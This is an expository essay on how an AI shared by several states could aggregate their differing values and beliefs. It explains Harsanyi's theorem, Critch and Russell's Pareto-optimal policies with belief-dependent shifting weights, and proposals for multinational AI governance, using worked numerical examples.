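# Harsanyi's theorem and Pareto-optimal policies for an AI shared by several nations

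## Several states, one AI: the problem and its basic concepts

An AI system with several owners has to act for all of them, and the owners may disagree about what they want and about how the world works. Social choice theory studies how to turn many parties' preferences into one decision. The theory of sequential decisions studies how a single agent should repeatedly act and observe when it is unsure of its surroundings. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) combined the two theories to study how such a system should act, and the owners they had in mind included states.

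Suppose two nations, allies or adversaries, must decide whether to deploy one very powerful and autonomous AI system together. If they cannot agree on how it should behave, each may prefer to build its own, and they may race to produce ever stronger military AI. A race leaves each nation less time to make its system safe and to check that the system pursues the goals its builders intended, so both lose. Critch says he did this work mainly to help avert that outcome.

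### Why share, and on what terms

In an interview with Daniel Filan, an AI safety podcast host, Critch argued for sharing control of powerful AI because it is fairer and because people who share something do not have to fight over it. States also have narrower reasons. A middling power that does not share may have no leading system at all. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, estimate that the United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent. They project, from figures they admit are shaky, that a single leading training run will cost around $6.6 billion by 2028. A country that cannot pay for this can either hold back and fall behind, or buy American or Chinese systems and depend on a supplier able to cut off service, copy its data or build foreign values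 into the product.

The leader's case for sharing is less obvious. One precedent is Intelsat, the international satellite organization that the United States and its allies set up in 1964, which Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) examines. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do all economically useful mental work as well as people can.) The United States had the technology and money to build a satellite network alone. It took partners largely because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, and imposing a network on other countries would have spoiled that victory. The leader of an AI project has another reason to share. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) warns that other states may expect a country with a national project to turn its AI against their security and sovereignty.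 Giving those states a real share in the project is one way to address that fear.

But no state will join on just any terms. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, an earlier version of his work with Russell, Critch (2017) argued that the question of whose values a joint AI ought to serve is moot unless joint ownership attracts each party. Otherwise the parties will get separate machines and the joint one will never exist. The same happens if bargaining is so hard or complicated that the negotiators give up. Whether the states build a shared AI therefore depends partly on what it would do and for whom.

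### Who would hold the votes

Some of this has begun to move beyond planning. On December 2, 2026, the French presidency announced a public-private research venture in *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). Seven European countries support it, as Libnanews reported in *Intelligence artificielle* (2026), and private partners have promised the non-profit laboratory €800 million over five years. Telecompaper reported in *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* (2026) that it was expected to start in the second quarter of 2027. A research laboratory is very different from one autonomous system that acts for seven governments. Designs for more ambitious projects are still proposals, and they mostly concern votes.

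The most concrete proposal is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a working note with a draft treaty attached. Nine founding states (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would lead an "Intelsat for AGI" in which votes are based on equity. The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity and the other eight founders a combined 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to countries that refrain from rival training runs. Later investors could buy the remaining 23 percent, but companies among them would get no vote. Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so in practice the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders, although the draft treaty includes only the first condition.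 The United States could block any major decision but could not pass one alone. Every founder would also hold kill switches for the project's data centers, in case the United States tried to take over the project.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, names its proposed AI institution after CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, but models it on ARPA, the American defense research agency now called DARPA. Under CFG's *Building CERN for AI* (2025), full members would vote, and partial members would get access only to less sensitive work. Each state would send one political representative to the board. A country's voting weight could depend partly on its investment, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. CFG also suggests a possible seat for the European Commission to break ties.

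Abecassis and colleagues sketch a partnership of mid-sized AI powers. They ask that member states oversee a leadership with room to act quickly, but leave most such choices to the founders. *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* describes a corporate route in which one or more companies would develop AGI and investors in many countries would hold shares that carry influence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would put the United States and China on an executive council that can take new steps only by consensus. The two countries would share the means to stop a technology rather than share control of an AI.

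These rules all determine who may instruct the AI and how many of them must agree, but none specifies what the AI should maximize when its owners want different things. Forethought comes closest to doing so. Its note counts the AI's "alignment targets", the basic aims its developers train into it, among the major decisions, and its draft treaty would let members forbid an AI that is loyal to any single country or person. That would exclude some objectives without choosing among the rest. The board also can't vote on each hard case as it comes up, because an autonomous system will meet situations that no board has discussed. In those situations it will make some compromise between its owners, whether or not anyone has written that compromise down.

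### One dam, two owners

An invented example can introduce the theory's basic terms. Two states, Upland and Lowland, own an AI that runs a dam on the river they share. Upland wants electricity from the turbines, mostly in winter, and Lowland wants water for its fields.

A *principal* is a party that an agent acts for. The dam's AI has two, Upland and Lowland. Their ministries, voters and power companies do not count as separate principals, which is a large simplification.

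A *policy* is a rule for what the AI does after every possible history of observations and actions. For example, "Each month, release water if the rain gauges have so far recorded less than the average, and otherwise hold it" is a policy because it covers whatever the gauges may show. "Release water in April" is not a policy, since it leaves out the other months. The rule may also depend on a coin toss.

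A party's *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes so that the party prefers whichever option has the higher expected number. Suppose Upland assigns 10 to a winter without power cuts, 6 to a winter with occasional cuts and 0 to a winter of long blackouts. The 6 means that Upland would be indifferent between occasional cuts for certain and a gamble with a 60 percent chance of no cuts and a 40 percent chance of long blackouts.

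A *prior* is the set of probabilities that a party assigns before the AI starts making observations. Upland puts the probability of a wet year at 75 percent and Lowland puts it at 25 percent. Critch and Russell assume that each side knows the other's figure, has taken it into account and still keeps its own.

*Expected utility* combines the two, as the average of a party's utilities weighted by its probabilities. If the AI always keeps the reservoir full, Upland expects no cuts in a wet year and occasional cuts in a dry one, so its expected utility is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 6 = 9. With Lowland's forecast the same utilities would average only 7. In the notation of Critch and Russell, principal *j* values a policy π at

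$$\mathbb{E}^{j}[U^{j};\pi]=\sum_{\bar{s}}\mathbb{P}^{j}(\bar{s};\pi)\,U^{j}(\bar{s})$$

where $\bar{s}$ is a whole course of events, $\mathbb{P}^{j}$ is the probability that principal *j* gives it if the AI follows π, and $U^{j}$ is the utility that *j* attaches to it.

The formula has a *j* on both the probabilities and the utilities, so states can differ in either. Suppose the AI must decide whether to release water to the fields in April, which would save the crops if the summer is dry and rot them if it is wet. Lowland favors the release and Upland opposes it. They differ over values, since Upland cares about winter power and would want to keep the water behind the dam even if it accepted Lowland's forecast. They also differ over facts, since Upland expects rain and would object even if it cared only about crops. Rainfall measurements will eventually settle whose forecast was right,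 but not whether a harvest matters more than a heated house. Real negotiators can rarely separate the two kinds of disagreement so cleanly. Critch told Filan that he wants people with diverse beliefs, not just diverse preferences, to be able to share control of AI.

In this example, the engineers offer four policies. Each state uses its own prior to calculate its expected utility for each policy. The last three columns each show a weighted sum of the two expected utilities.

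| Policy | Upland | Lowland | Weights ½ and ½ | Weights ¾ and ¼ | Weights ¼ and ¾ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold: keep the reservoir full | 9 | 3 | 6 | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| Share: divide the water according to the gauges | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Release: fields first | 4 | 9 | 6.5 | 5.25 | 7.75 |
| Calendar: the same release every month | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A policy is *Pareto-optimal* when no other policy is better for one principal without being worse for another. Calendar fails this test because Share is better for both states. If these four policies are the only candidates, the other three pass. Pareto-optimality is therefore a weak requirement, which rules out waste but doesn't determine who should get the water.

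Waste can still prevent an agreement. Critch explained to Filan that each party compares the joint plan with its best alternative to a deal, and that a needlessly poor plan may fall below that alternative. Suppose Lowland could build its own dam and expect 6.5 from it. Lowland would leave if offered Calendar but stay if offered Share, and Upland would be better off too. On this view, Pareto-optimality is mainly a way to make the parties more likely to cooperate at all, and Critch does not present it as a full account of what is right.

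The AI multiplies each principal's utility by a number, called a *weight*, and maximizes the sum. With equal weights, the AI in the table picks Share. With a weight of three quarters on Upland it picks Hold, and with three quarters on Lowland it picks Release. No choice of weights makes it pick Calendar. Weights are meaningful only if the utilities have a common scale. Otherwise, Lowland could multiply all its utilities by ten and dominate the sum.

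A weight also differs from a vote. In Forethought's design, 52 percent of the votes wins every ordinary decision. An AI that gave American utility a weight of 0.52 would still decide against the United States whenever the other countries' losses would clearly exceed the American gain.

The last two terms, *ex ante* and *ex post*, describe when a policy is judged. An ex ante judgment uses each party's beliefs before events unfold, and an ex post judgment uses the outcomes that result. For example, a clause might give Upland's turbines first claim on the water in a wet year and Lowland's fields first claim in a dry one. Both states may like this clause ex ante, since each thinks it has a 75 percent chance of coming first. But both also know from the start that, ex post, one of them will come second.

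The main answers differ on whether the AI's policy should contain such a clause. With *fixed weights*, the form supported by a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, the AI maximizes one weighted sum of the states' utilities, and the weights never change. Critch and Russell proved that such a policy can fail to be Pareto-optimal when the states' beliefs differ. Their alternative is *shifting weights*, which give more influence to the state whose beliefs better predicted what the AI observed, much as the clause about wet and dry years does. An AI with *pooled beliefs* would first merge the two forecasts, perhaps into an even chance of rain, and use the merged forecast on behalf of both states. The clause may then lose its appeal, because it looked so good only while each state trusted its own forecast. All of these rules need starting weights, and *fairness or bargaining* would have to determine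 whether Upland begins with half the weight, three quarters or some other share.

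## Fixed weights: Harsanyi's theorem and the case for it

Harsanyi's theorem covers cases in which the parties want different things but assign the same probabilities to the results of any policy. Suppose, for example, that Upland and Lowland hire one weather forecaster and both accept her probabilities, so that they now disagree only about how to use the water.

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, wanted to support utilitarianism, the ethical doctrine that the best choice is the one with the largest total well-being. Earlier utilitarians such as Mill and Sidgwick had taken for granted that well-being should be added up, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) point out in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, but Harsanyi argued for it. The parties in his theorem were the members of a society, and the joint agent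 was an observer who judges on behalf of them all. The mathematics stays the same when the parties are states and the joint agent is an AI.

### What Harsanyi proved

Harsanyi's first assumption is that each party's preferences between risky prospects satisfy the four axioms of expected-utility theory. The party can compare any two prospects, and its preferences do not form cycles. If it prefers one prospect to another, adding the same chance of a third prospect to both does not change that preference (the *independence* axiom). No outcome is so good or so bad that even the slightest chance of it would settle every choice. A party that satisfies all four axioms behaves as if it maximized the expected value of a utility function like Upland's.

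He then assumed the same of the joint agent, which has its own preferences over the same prospects. Finally, he assumed a Pareto condition linking the joint agent to the parties: if every party is indifferent between two prospects, so is the joint agent. Each prospect is a lottery with stated odds, so the parties share the same probabilities and can disagree only about how much they like the prizes.

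From these assumptions it follows that the joint agent's utility is a weighted sum of the parties' utilities. In the notation that Mongin and Pivato use in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, for every lottery *p*,

$$W(p)=a_1U_1(p)+a_2U_2(p)+\dots+a_nU_n(p)+b$$

The constant *b* doesn't affect choices. The weights $a_i$ are the same for every lottery, so the joint agent uses them in every decision. In the 1955 version some weights could be negative, and an AI with a negative weight on Lowland would try to harm it. All the weights can be positive under a stronger Pareto condition, which requires the joint agent to prefer a prospect whenever at least one party prefers it and no party prefers the alternative.

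Why should the answer be a sum, and not a product or a minimum? Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain it with two people and some fruit, and their argument also works for the dam. Imagine a turbine hall that would benefit only Upland and a canal that would benefit only Lowland. Compare two ways of letting a coin decide what to build:

- Heads brings both projects and tails brings neither.
- Heads brings the turbines alone and tails brings the canal alone.

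With either coin toss, Upland has a one-half chance of getting its turbines and Lowland has a one-half chance of getting its canal. Both states are indifferent between the tosses, so the joint agent must be too. If the joint agent's utility is zero when neither project goes ahead, its expected utility from the first toss is half the value of having both projects. Its expected utility from the second is half the value of the turbines plus half the value of the canal. These are equal, so the value of having both projects is the value of the turbines plus the value of the canal. Since the turbines affect only Upland, the Pareto condition requires the joint agent to value them in proportion to Upland's own utility, and the constant of proportionality is Upland's weight.

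The argument assumes that the parties' outcomes can occur in any combination. Harsanyi's proof needed this assumption too, but he didn't state it explicitly until 1992. It may fail for a shared river, since the water behind Upland's dam can't also be in Lowland's fields. The theorem still holds without the assumption, but more than one set of weights may then fit the same preferences.

### A proof by geometry

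Critch and Russell reach a closely related result without requiring the joint agent to have preferences of its own. The states only have to choose a Pareto-optimal policy from those available, and the proof is simple enough to draw on graph paper.

Take two states, A and B, that agree on all probabilities and can choose among four policies.

| Policy | A's expected utility | B's expected utility | The AI picks it when A's weight is |
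|---|---|---|---|
| Favor A | 10 | 2 | above 5/8 |
| Balance | 7 | 7 | between 1/3 and 5/8 |
| Favor B | 1 | 10 | below 1/3 |
| Lean to A | 8 | 4 | never |

If A's weight is *w* and B's is 1 − *w*, the weighted sums are 2 + 8*w* for Favor A, 7 for Balance, 10 − 9*w* for Favor B and 4 + 4*w* for Lean to A. Balance beats Favor B when *w* is above 1/3 and beats Favor A when *w* is below 5/8. Each limit depends on how much one nation gains and the other loses when the AI switches policies. Moving from Balance to Favor A gives A 3 more and B 5 less, so the AI does it only if A's weight is at least five thirds of B's.

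No other single policy Pareto-dominates Lean to A, because Favor A is worse for B, and Balance and Favor B are worse for A. But no weight makes the AI choose Lean to A, because A's weight would have to be below 1/2 for it to have a higher weighted total than Favor A, and above 3/4 for it to have a higher one than Balance. Suppose the AI instead draws lots on its first day, then follows Favor A with probability 1/3 and Balance with probability 2/3. A expects 8, the same as under Lean to A, and B expects 5.33 instead of 4. So Lean to A is not Pareto-optimal once the AI is allowed to mix policies.

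The general proof uses the same ideas. Each policy corresponds to a point on a graph, with A's expected utility on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical axis. A mixture of two policies lies on the straight line between their points, because its expected utilities are weighted averages of theirs. The set of achievable points is therefore *convex*, meaning it has no dents or holes. In the example, it is a triangle with corners at Favor A, Balance and Favor B, and Lean to A lies inside it.

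For any Pareto-optimal point, the points that are better for both states lie above it and to its right, and none of them is achievable. A straight line can separate any two convex regions that do not overlap, and this one must pass through the Pareto-optimal point. It can't slope upward, or it would cut into the region above and to the right. For any line that does not slope upward, there are nonnegative weights that give every point on it the same weighted sum of the two utilities. Everything achievable lies on the line or on the side where that sum is lower, so no available policy has a higher weighted sum than the Pareto-optimal one. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, uses a separating line of this kind to derive a slightly weaker utilitarian rule from axioms about the joint agent.

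Conversely, if both weights are positive, any policy that maximizes the weighted sum is Pareto-optimal. Critch and Russell state their lemma for weights of zero as well, which is slightly too broad. If two policies were equally good for A, an AI that gave B no weight could pick the one that was worse for B.

Nothing so far has depended on the states' sharing their beliefs. Each could have used its own probabilities to work out its expected utility, and the drawing would look the same. Shared beliefs matter because they permit one more step:

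$$w\,\mathbb{E}[U^{A}]+(1-w)\,\mathbb{E}[U^{B}]=\mathbb{E}[\,wU^{A}+(1-w)\,U^{B}\,]$$

The right-hand side makes sense only if both expectations use the same probabilities. When they do, the AI can treat the weighted sum as one utility function, update one set of probabilities as observations arrive, and keep the weights fixed. Critch and Russell get this result as a special case of a theorem in which the weights change if beliefs differ.

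The geometric proof gives weights for one particular set of policies, and the states could settle on other weights when they face another set. Harsanyi's proof covers more, because his joint agent ranks all conceivable prospects and so has to use the same weights for all of them. The difference is small for an AI that adopts a single policy for its whole working life, since that policy already covers every later choice.

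### Why keep the weights fixed?

Harsanyi thought his assumptions "almost trivial". When critics suggested that a society might reasonably break the axioms of expected utility, he asked in the title of his reply whether welfare economists have a special exemption from rationality. He believed that anyone deciding for a group should meet the same standards as a person deciding for herself. The case for fixed weights is that the parties lose something by departing from them.

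The plainest problem with changing the weights between decisions is that it can leave every state worse off. Suppose states A and B share two rivers, face the four policies above on each, and can add up their utilities from both. If the AI gave most of the weight to A at one river and to B at the other, it would choose Favor A and then Favor B. A would get 11 and B would get 12. Balance on both rivers would have given each of them 14, so both lose by taking turns, even though it may look fair. Both would also do better with Balance than with a fair coin that chose between Favor A and Favor B on a single river, which would give A an expected 5.5 and B an expected 6. Both states could prefer the coin only if each thought it was biased in its own favor.

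A joint agent without a consistent ranking can also lose money to anyone who notices the inconsistency. Majority voting has this weakness. Suppose three states vote on plans X, Y and Z. The first state ranks them X, Y, Z, the second Y, Z, X, and the third Z, X, Y. If the AI currently follows plan Z, a majority will pay a small fee to switch to Y. Another majority will then pay to switch from Y to X, and a third will pay to switch from X back to Z. Someone who sells the switches can repeat this cycle until the states run out of money. Philosophers call this a *money pump*. It can't happen to an AI that maximizes a fixed weighted sum, because the AI ranks plans by a single number, and such a ranking can't contain a cycle.

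An agent that maximizes the expected value of one utility function is also consistent over time. The plan that is best at the start is still the best way to continue from any later point, given what the agent has seen by then. Critch and Russell take this from Richard Bellman, who formulated it in the 1950s as the principle of optimality. Because of this consistency, the states' inspectors could test the AI's choices in the tenth year against the same formula that their governments signed in the first.

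These arguments are not equally strong. The argument about unclaimed gains needs only the states' own preferences. Money pumps count against cyclic preferences, but an agent without cyclic preferences can still violate the independence axiom. The argument from consistency over time is meant to rule out those violations too, and the economist Peter Hammond has used it to defend the expected-utility axioms for a social observer. Mongin reported in 1994 that decision theorists were still arguing over whether independence follows from consistency over time, and that few still regarded independence as beyond dispute.

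### Does the sum measure welfare?

The economist Amartya Sen accepted Harsanyi's mathematics but denied that it supports utilitarianism, and Weymark (1991) developed the objection in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*. The utilities in the theorem come from choices between gambles, as did Upland's 6 out of 10 for a winter with occasional power cuts. Perhaps occasional cuts are quite bad for Upland's people, and the score is as high as 6 because their government hates to gamble. If utility rose with the square root of welfare, the 6 would correspond to a welfare of 3.6 on the same ten-point scale, and adding up such utilities would not give total welfare.

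Expected-utility theory can't rule this out. If a set of numbers ranks Upland's prospects correctly, so do the cubes of those numbers. The original numbers are special only because they make the utility of a gamble equal the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its prizes, and this property doesn't show that they measure how well people live.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk compare giving two people five units of well-being each with giving one person ten and the other none. The total is ten both times, so a utilitarian is indifferent. If utility is the square root of well-being, the utilities sum to about 4.5 and 3.2, so the equal outcome is better. The theorem then supports *prioritarianism*, the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. So even on Sen's reading, the theorem implies that the right attitude to inequality between people depends on the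 right attitude to risk within one life.

Harsanyi replied that Sen was proposing a camouflage operation, in which society would go on maximizing the sum of these utilities but refuse to call them welfare. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, concedes that this misses Sen's point, but thinks the point is weaker than it seems. Before decision theory, people could say that one life was better than another, but "well-being" had no definite scale for saying by how much. Sen's objection is that utility may not match such a scale, so it requires one to exist. If none existed, Harsanyi was free to use gambles to supply one. Rival methods make questionable assumptions of their own. Asking how many years in poor health are worth one year in good health, for example, assumes that a second good year is worth as much as the first.

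Mongin and Pivato take a middle position. They argue that Sen showed only that the utilities might not measure welfare, and that additional axioms can connect the two for anyone who finds those axioms convincing. Mongin's earlier article, however, reported that when experimenters measured strength of preference separately, their results mostly did not match the utilities inferred from gambles.

This objection is a bigger problem for a utilitarian than for two states with a dam. To find an efficient policy, the AI needs to know only which risky prospects each state would accept in place of which others, and utilities derived from gambles represent exactly that. The objection does apply to the claim that equal weights are fair, because equal weights on two arbitrary scales mean nothing. Greaves grants the critics that Harsanyi derived a weighted sum and that nothing in his assumptions makes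 the weights equal. Mongin's version of the theorem covers all possible utility functions at once, with the same weights for all of them, but he still needs a further axiom, that it makes no difference which party is which, to make the weights equal. Two states of very different size and power may not accept that axiom, so they still have to bargain over the weights.

### Fair chances

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond raised another objection to the theorem. Suppose the AI has to award something that A and B can't divide, such as the region's only flood barrier. The winner gets a utility of 1 and the loser gets 0. The AI can give the barrier to A or toss a fair coin for it. With equal weights, the expected sum of utilities is 1 either way, so Harsanyi's joint agent is indifferent. Diamond thought that it should prefer the coin, because the coin gives B a fair chance. The problem gets worse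 if A values the barrier at 1.01, because an AI with equal weights then gives it to A every time.

Harsanyi first answered that the joint agent should obey the ordinary rules of rational choice. Sen called this circular, because people use examples like Diamond's to test whether those rules are right for a joint agent. Harsanyi also argued that B had already had its fair chance. Before anyone is born, a "great lottery of life" decides who will be in which position, and an extra coin toss adds nothing to it. Simon Grant and colleagues objected in 2010 that a lottery over who one is need not follow the same axioms as a lottery over what one gets. The argument is even weaker for states, because Lowland's negotiators know which state they represent and are unlikely to accept an imaginary draw as compensation for a real barrier.

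A better reply is that an AI that strictly prefers a coin toss to an outright award would never award the barrier. Suppose the coin lands for A. The AI can now give A the barrier or toss again, and it prefers to toss again. To stop, it has to treat B's lost chance as a reason, so its choices depend on what might have happened as well as on what still can. Some theorists see nothing wrong with that. Mark Machina imagined a mother who has one present for two children and would rather draw lots than choose between them, and he considered her rational.

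The dispute is fairly simple to resolve for a shared AI, because it concerns Harsanyi's assumption that the joint agent has expected-utility preferences. The geometric proof does not use that assumption. When no compromise like Balance is available, a coin toss between the two awards is Pareto-optimal. It maximizes a weighted sum, but only in a tie with both outright awards. The states can therefore write the coin toss into the AI's policy without losing efficiency, but they can't make the AI prefer the toss just by giving it a weighted sum to maximize.

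People who care about equality also have to decide whether to measure it before the outcome is known (ex ante) or after (ex post). Mongin and Pivato discuss an example by Adler and Sanchirico. One prospect gives 3 to A and 1 to B for certain. Another gives 4 to one of them and nothing to the other, with even odds. The total is always 4, so an AI with equal weights is indifferent. The gamble is more equal ex ante, since each party expects 2, but the sure division is more equal ex post, since both parties end up with something. A treaty that only told the AI to be fair would not settle which measure to use.

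### Patient and impatient states

Even if the states share all their beliefs, the AI's priorities may change over time because states differ in patience as well as in goals. A *discount factor* measures patience. With a factor of 0.9, a benefit next year counts nine tenths as much as the same benefit this year. A government that faces an election soon may have a lower factor than one that plans decades ahead.

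Let $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$ be the two states' discount factors. A's utility for a whole course of events is the sum of its yearly benefits, each multiplied by $\delta_A^{t}$, where *t* is the number of years from the start. If the AI gives A's utility a fixed weight $w_A$, then its effective weight on what happens to A in year *t* is $w_A\delta_A^{t}$. The ratio between the two states' effective weights is

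$$\frac{w_A}{w_B}\left(\frac{\delta_A}{\delta_B}\right)^{t}$$

This ratio stays constant only if the states are equally patient. Suppose they start with equal weights, and A's annual discount factor is 0.95 while B's is 0.9. After 13 years, a benefit to A counts about twice as much as the same benefit to B, and after 50 years about 15 times as much. Both states could calculate this shift at the start, because it comes entirely from their discount factors and not from new information or persuasion.

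At the outset, it is a good deal for both. B cares relatively more about the near future and A about the distant future, so B gets more of what it wants early and A gets more later, much as in a loan. In *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (May 2026), Bahmani, Paul and colleagues worked out what an agent should do in such cases. In their main example, Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. They can expand it at any time. Each pays $1 million and earns nothing in the year of the expansion, then earns $6 million a year afterward. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3. The paper's formula gives the following present values, in millions of dollars.

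| When the hotel expands | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| After one year | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| After two years | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| After three years | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

Alice wants to expand at once and Bob never wants to. The total is highest if they wait exactly two years. If they wait for the second year, Bob gains 0.56 and Alice loses 0.44, but if they waited for a third, Bob would gain only 0.19 and Alice would lose 0.30. Alice and Bob earn the same income and face no uncertainty, so the delay comes entirely from their difference in patience.

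The optimal agent has to keep track of how many years have passed, because the right decision in the third year differs from the right decision in the first, even though the hotel looks the same. An agent that ignores the year can reach at most 13.5 without randomizing. It reaches 13.67 if it keeps the old hotel each year with probability three quarters and otherwise expands. (The paper prints this probability as one quarter, but the formula gives 13.67 only for three quarters.) Bahmani and colleagues proved that finding the best rule that ignores the year is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast for all large cases. The best rule that uses the year can be found quickly, provided the discount factors are not too close together.

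Their method also shows precisely how the most patient party prevails. It first finds the policy that party would choose alone, using the others' preferences only to break ties. The agent follows this policy in the long run. The method then works out when the agent should depart from it early on to please the less patient parties. This early period can be long. In one case they construct, the discount factors are 10/19 and 11/21, less than half a percent apart, and the less patient party gets its way for about 760 steps.

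States that found this drift unfair might tell the AI to reset the weights to equal every year. In the hotel example, the agent would then calculate every January that it was best to wait two more years, so it would never expand. The total would be 13.5, compared with 14.11 under the two-year plan.

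## Shifting weights: rewarding the state that predicts better

Harsanyi's formula applies only when the parties share the same beliefs. If Upland and Lowland have different rain forecasts, both may prefer a policy that no AI with fixed weights would carry out.

### A bet on a cake

Critch and Russell demonstrate this with two people and a cake. Alice and Bob own a robot that will look at the cake and then give it all to Alice, give it all to Bob or cut it in half. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the cake's color, but they disagree about what it will be. Alice thinks it is 90 percent likely to be red and 10 percent likely to be green. Bob thinks the reverse, and each knows what the other thinks.

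Suppose they tell the robot to give Alice the cake if it is red and Bob the cake if it is green. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27. Bob also expects 27, because he is just as confident that the cake is green. If the robot always cut the cake in half, each would get 20. So both prefer the bet, although both know that one of them will get nothing.

Now suppose the robot puts a fixed weight *r* on Alice and 1 − *r* on Bob, and maximizes the weighted sum after seeing the cake. Giving everything to Alice scores 30*r*, cutting the cake in half scores 20, and giving everything to Bob scores 30(1 − *r*). None of these scores depends on the color. Alice therefore gets the whole cake if *r* is above 2/3, Bob gets it if *r* is below 1/3, and they share it if *r* is in between.

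No fixed *r* gives both Alice and Bob 27, even at exactly 1/3 or 2/3, where two options tie and the robot could use the color to choose between them. At 1/3 the tie is between sharing the cake and giving it to Bob, so Alice can't expect more than 20. Likewise, Bob can't expect more than 20 at 2/3.

The bet does maximize a weighted sum if the robot calculates it before anyone sees the cake. With equal weights on what Alice and Bob each expect, the bet scores 27 and sharing scores 20. The conflict appears only if the robot applies equal weights again after seeing the color, because sharing then scores higher. To carry out the plan its owners chose, the robot must at that point give more weight to whoever was right.

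A small disagreement would not have made the bet worthwhile. The first half of the cake is worth 20 to each of them and the second only 10, so each must be more than two-thirds confident to risk the first half for the second. If Alice and Bob were each only 60 percent confident, the bet would be worth 18 to each, less than the 20 that half a cake is worth. If they agreed about the color, no bet on it could benefit both.

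### The theorem and its proof

Critch and Russell's theorem covers any number of observations and actions. Let the starting weights of states A and B be $w_A$ and $w_B$. After a history *h*, in which the AI has taken actions *a* and made observations *o*, it chooses its next action to maximize

$$w_A\,\mathbb{P}^{A}(o\mid a)\,\mathbb{E}^{A}[U^{A}\mid h]\;+\;w_B\,\mathbb{P}^{B}(o\mid a)\,\mathbb{E}^{B}[U^{B}\mid h]$$

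The factor $\mathbb{P}^{A}(o\mid a)$ is A's *likelihood*, the probability that A's beliefs gave to what the AI has observed. It takes the AI's actions as given, so a state gains nothing by predicting what the AI will do. The factor $\mathbb{E}^{A}[U^{A}\mid h]$ is the utility A would expect from the action after updating its own beliefs on the same observations. Every Pareto-optimal policy follows this rule at every point for some pair of starting weights, and any policy that follows it with both weights positive is Pareto-optimal.

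In the cake example with equal starting weights, if the cake is red, the weights become 0.5 × 0.9 for Alice and 0.5 × 0.1 for Bob. Alice then has 90 percent of the total weight, well above the two thirds she needs to get the whole cake. The robot also carries out the bet with unequal starting weights, as long as Alice's is between 2/11 and 9/11.

The proof begins with the geometric result that a Pareto-optimal policy maximizes $w_A\mathbb{E}^{A}[U^{A}]+w_B\mathbb{E}^{B}[U^{B}]$ at the outset. That result never needed shared beliefs.

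Imagine someone tosses a hidden coin before the AI starts work. With probability $w_A$ it lands for A, and the world works as A believes and the AI's job is to maximize A's utility. Otherwise the world works as B believes and the job is to maximize B's utility. The AI now has one set of probabilities and one utility function. A policy's expected utility is $w_A$ times the utility A expects from it plus $w_B$ times the utility B expects from it. This is the same sum as before, so the best policy for the imaginary problem is also Pareto-optimal for the two real states.

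An agent with a single goal should choose whatever has the highest expected utility given what it has seen. The AI can't see the coin, but its observations are evidence about how the coin landed. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the coin landed for A is proportional to $w_A$ times A's likelihood. Putting that probability into the AI's expected utility gives the formula above.

The coin is only a device for the proof, but in his solo paper Critch considers what it would mean to take it seriously. The weights would then be beliefs about which utility function is correct, and the AI would learn what it ought to want by observing the world. He calls this reading unnatural because it mixes facts with values. Still, he suggests that someone acting as a compromise between several outlooks might experience the shift in weights as discovering the answer to a moral question.

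If the states share all their beliefs, their likelihoods are always equal and cancel out, so the formula reduces to Harsanyi's. Equal likelihoods alone are not enough, because Upland and Lowland might predict every gauge reading identically and still disagree about something the AI never observes, such as how many people will live in the valley a century from now. Their weights would stay fixed, but the AI would have to calculate each state's expected utility using that state's own beliefs.

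### What a state gains by being right

Suppose Upland and Lowland, which put the chance of a wet year at 75 and 25 percent, start with equal weights. A wet first year shifts the weights to 3 to 1 in Upland's favor. If both states keep the same forecast for the next year, a second wet year shifts them to 9 to 1, and a dry one makes the weights equal again.

The AI judges what a policy would do for each state by that state's own beliefs, not by a view of its own. Suppose Lowland believes that flooding its fields in March washes salt out of the soil, and Upland thinks this is useless. The AI uses Lowland's belief when it considers what a flood would do for Lowland. If it floods the fields and sensors find as much salt as before, Lowland will have less confidence in flooding, so the AI will have less reason to do it again. Lowland's weight will also fall, because it had considered that reading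 unlikely. It will then have less influence over everything it wants from the AI, including things that have nothing to do with salt.

Under this rule, a state that forecasts rain well gains more say over values, even though rainfall data provide no evidence about values. Critch admits that this is counterintuitive, but he did not assume it. If the weights did not shift in this way, both states would have wanted to make some further bet when they chose the policy.

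Both states can favor the rule because each expects to gain from it. Alice sees a 90 percent chance that her weight will rise from 0.5 to 0.9 and a 10 percent chance that it will fall to 0.1, so she expects 0.82 on average. Bob expects the same for himself. Their expectations can't both be right, because the two weights must add up to 1.

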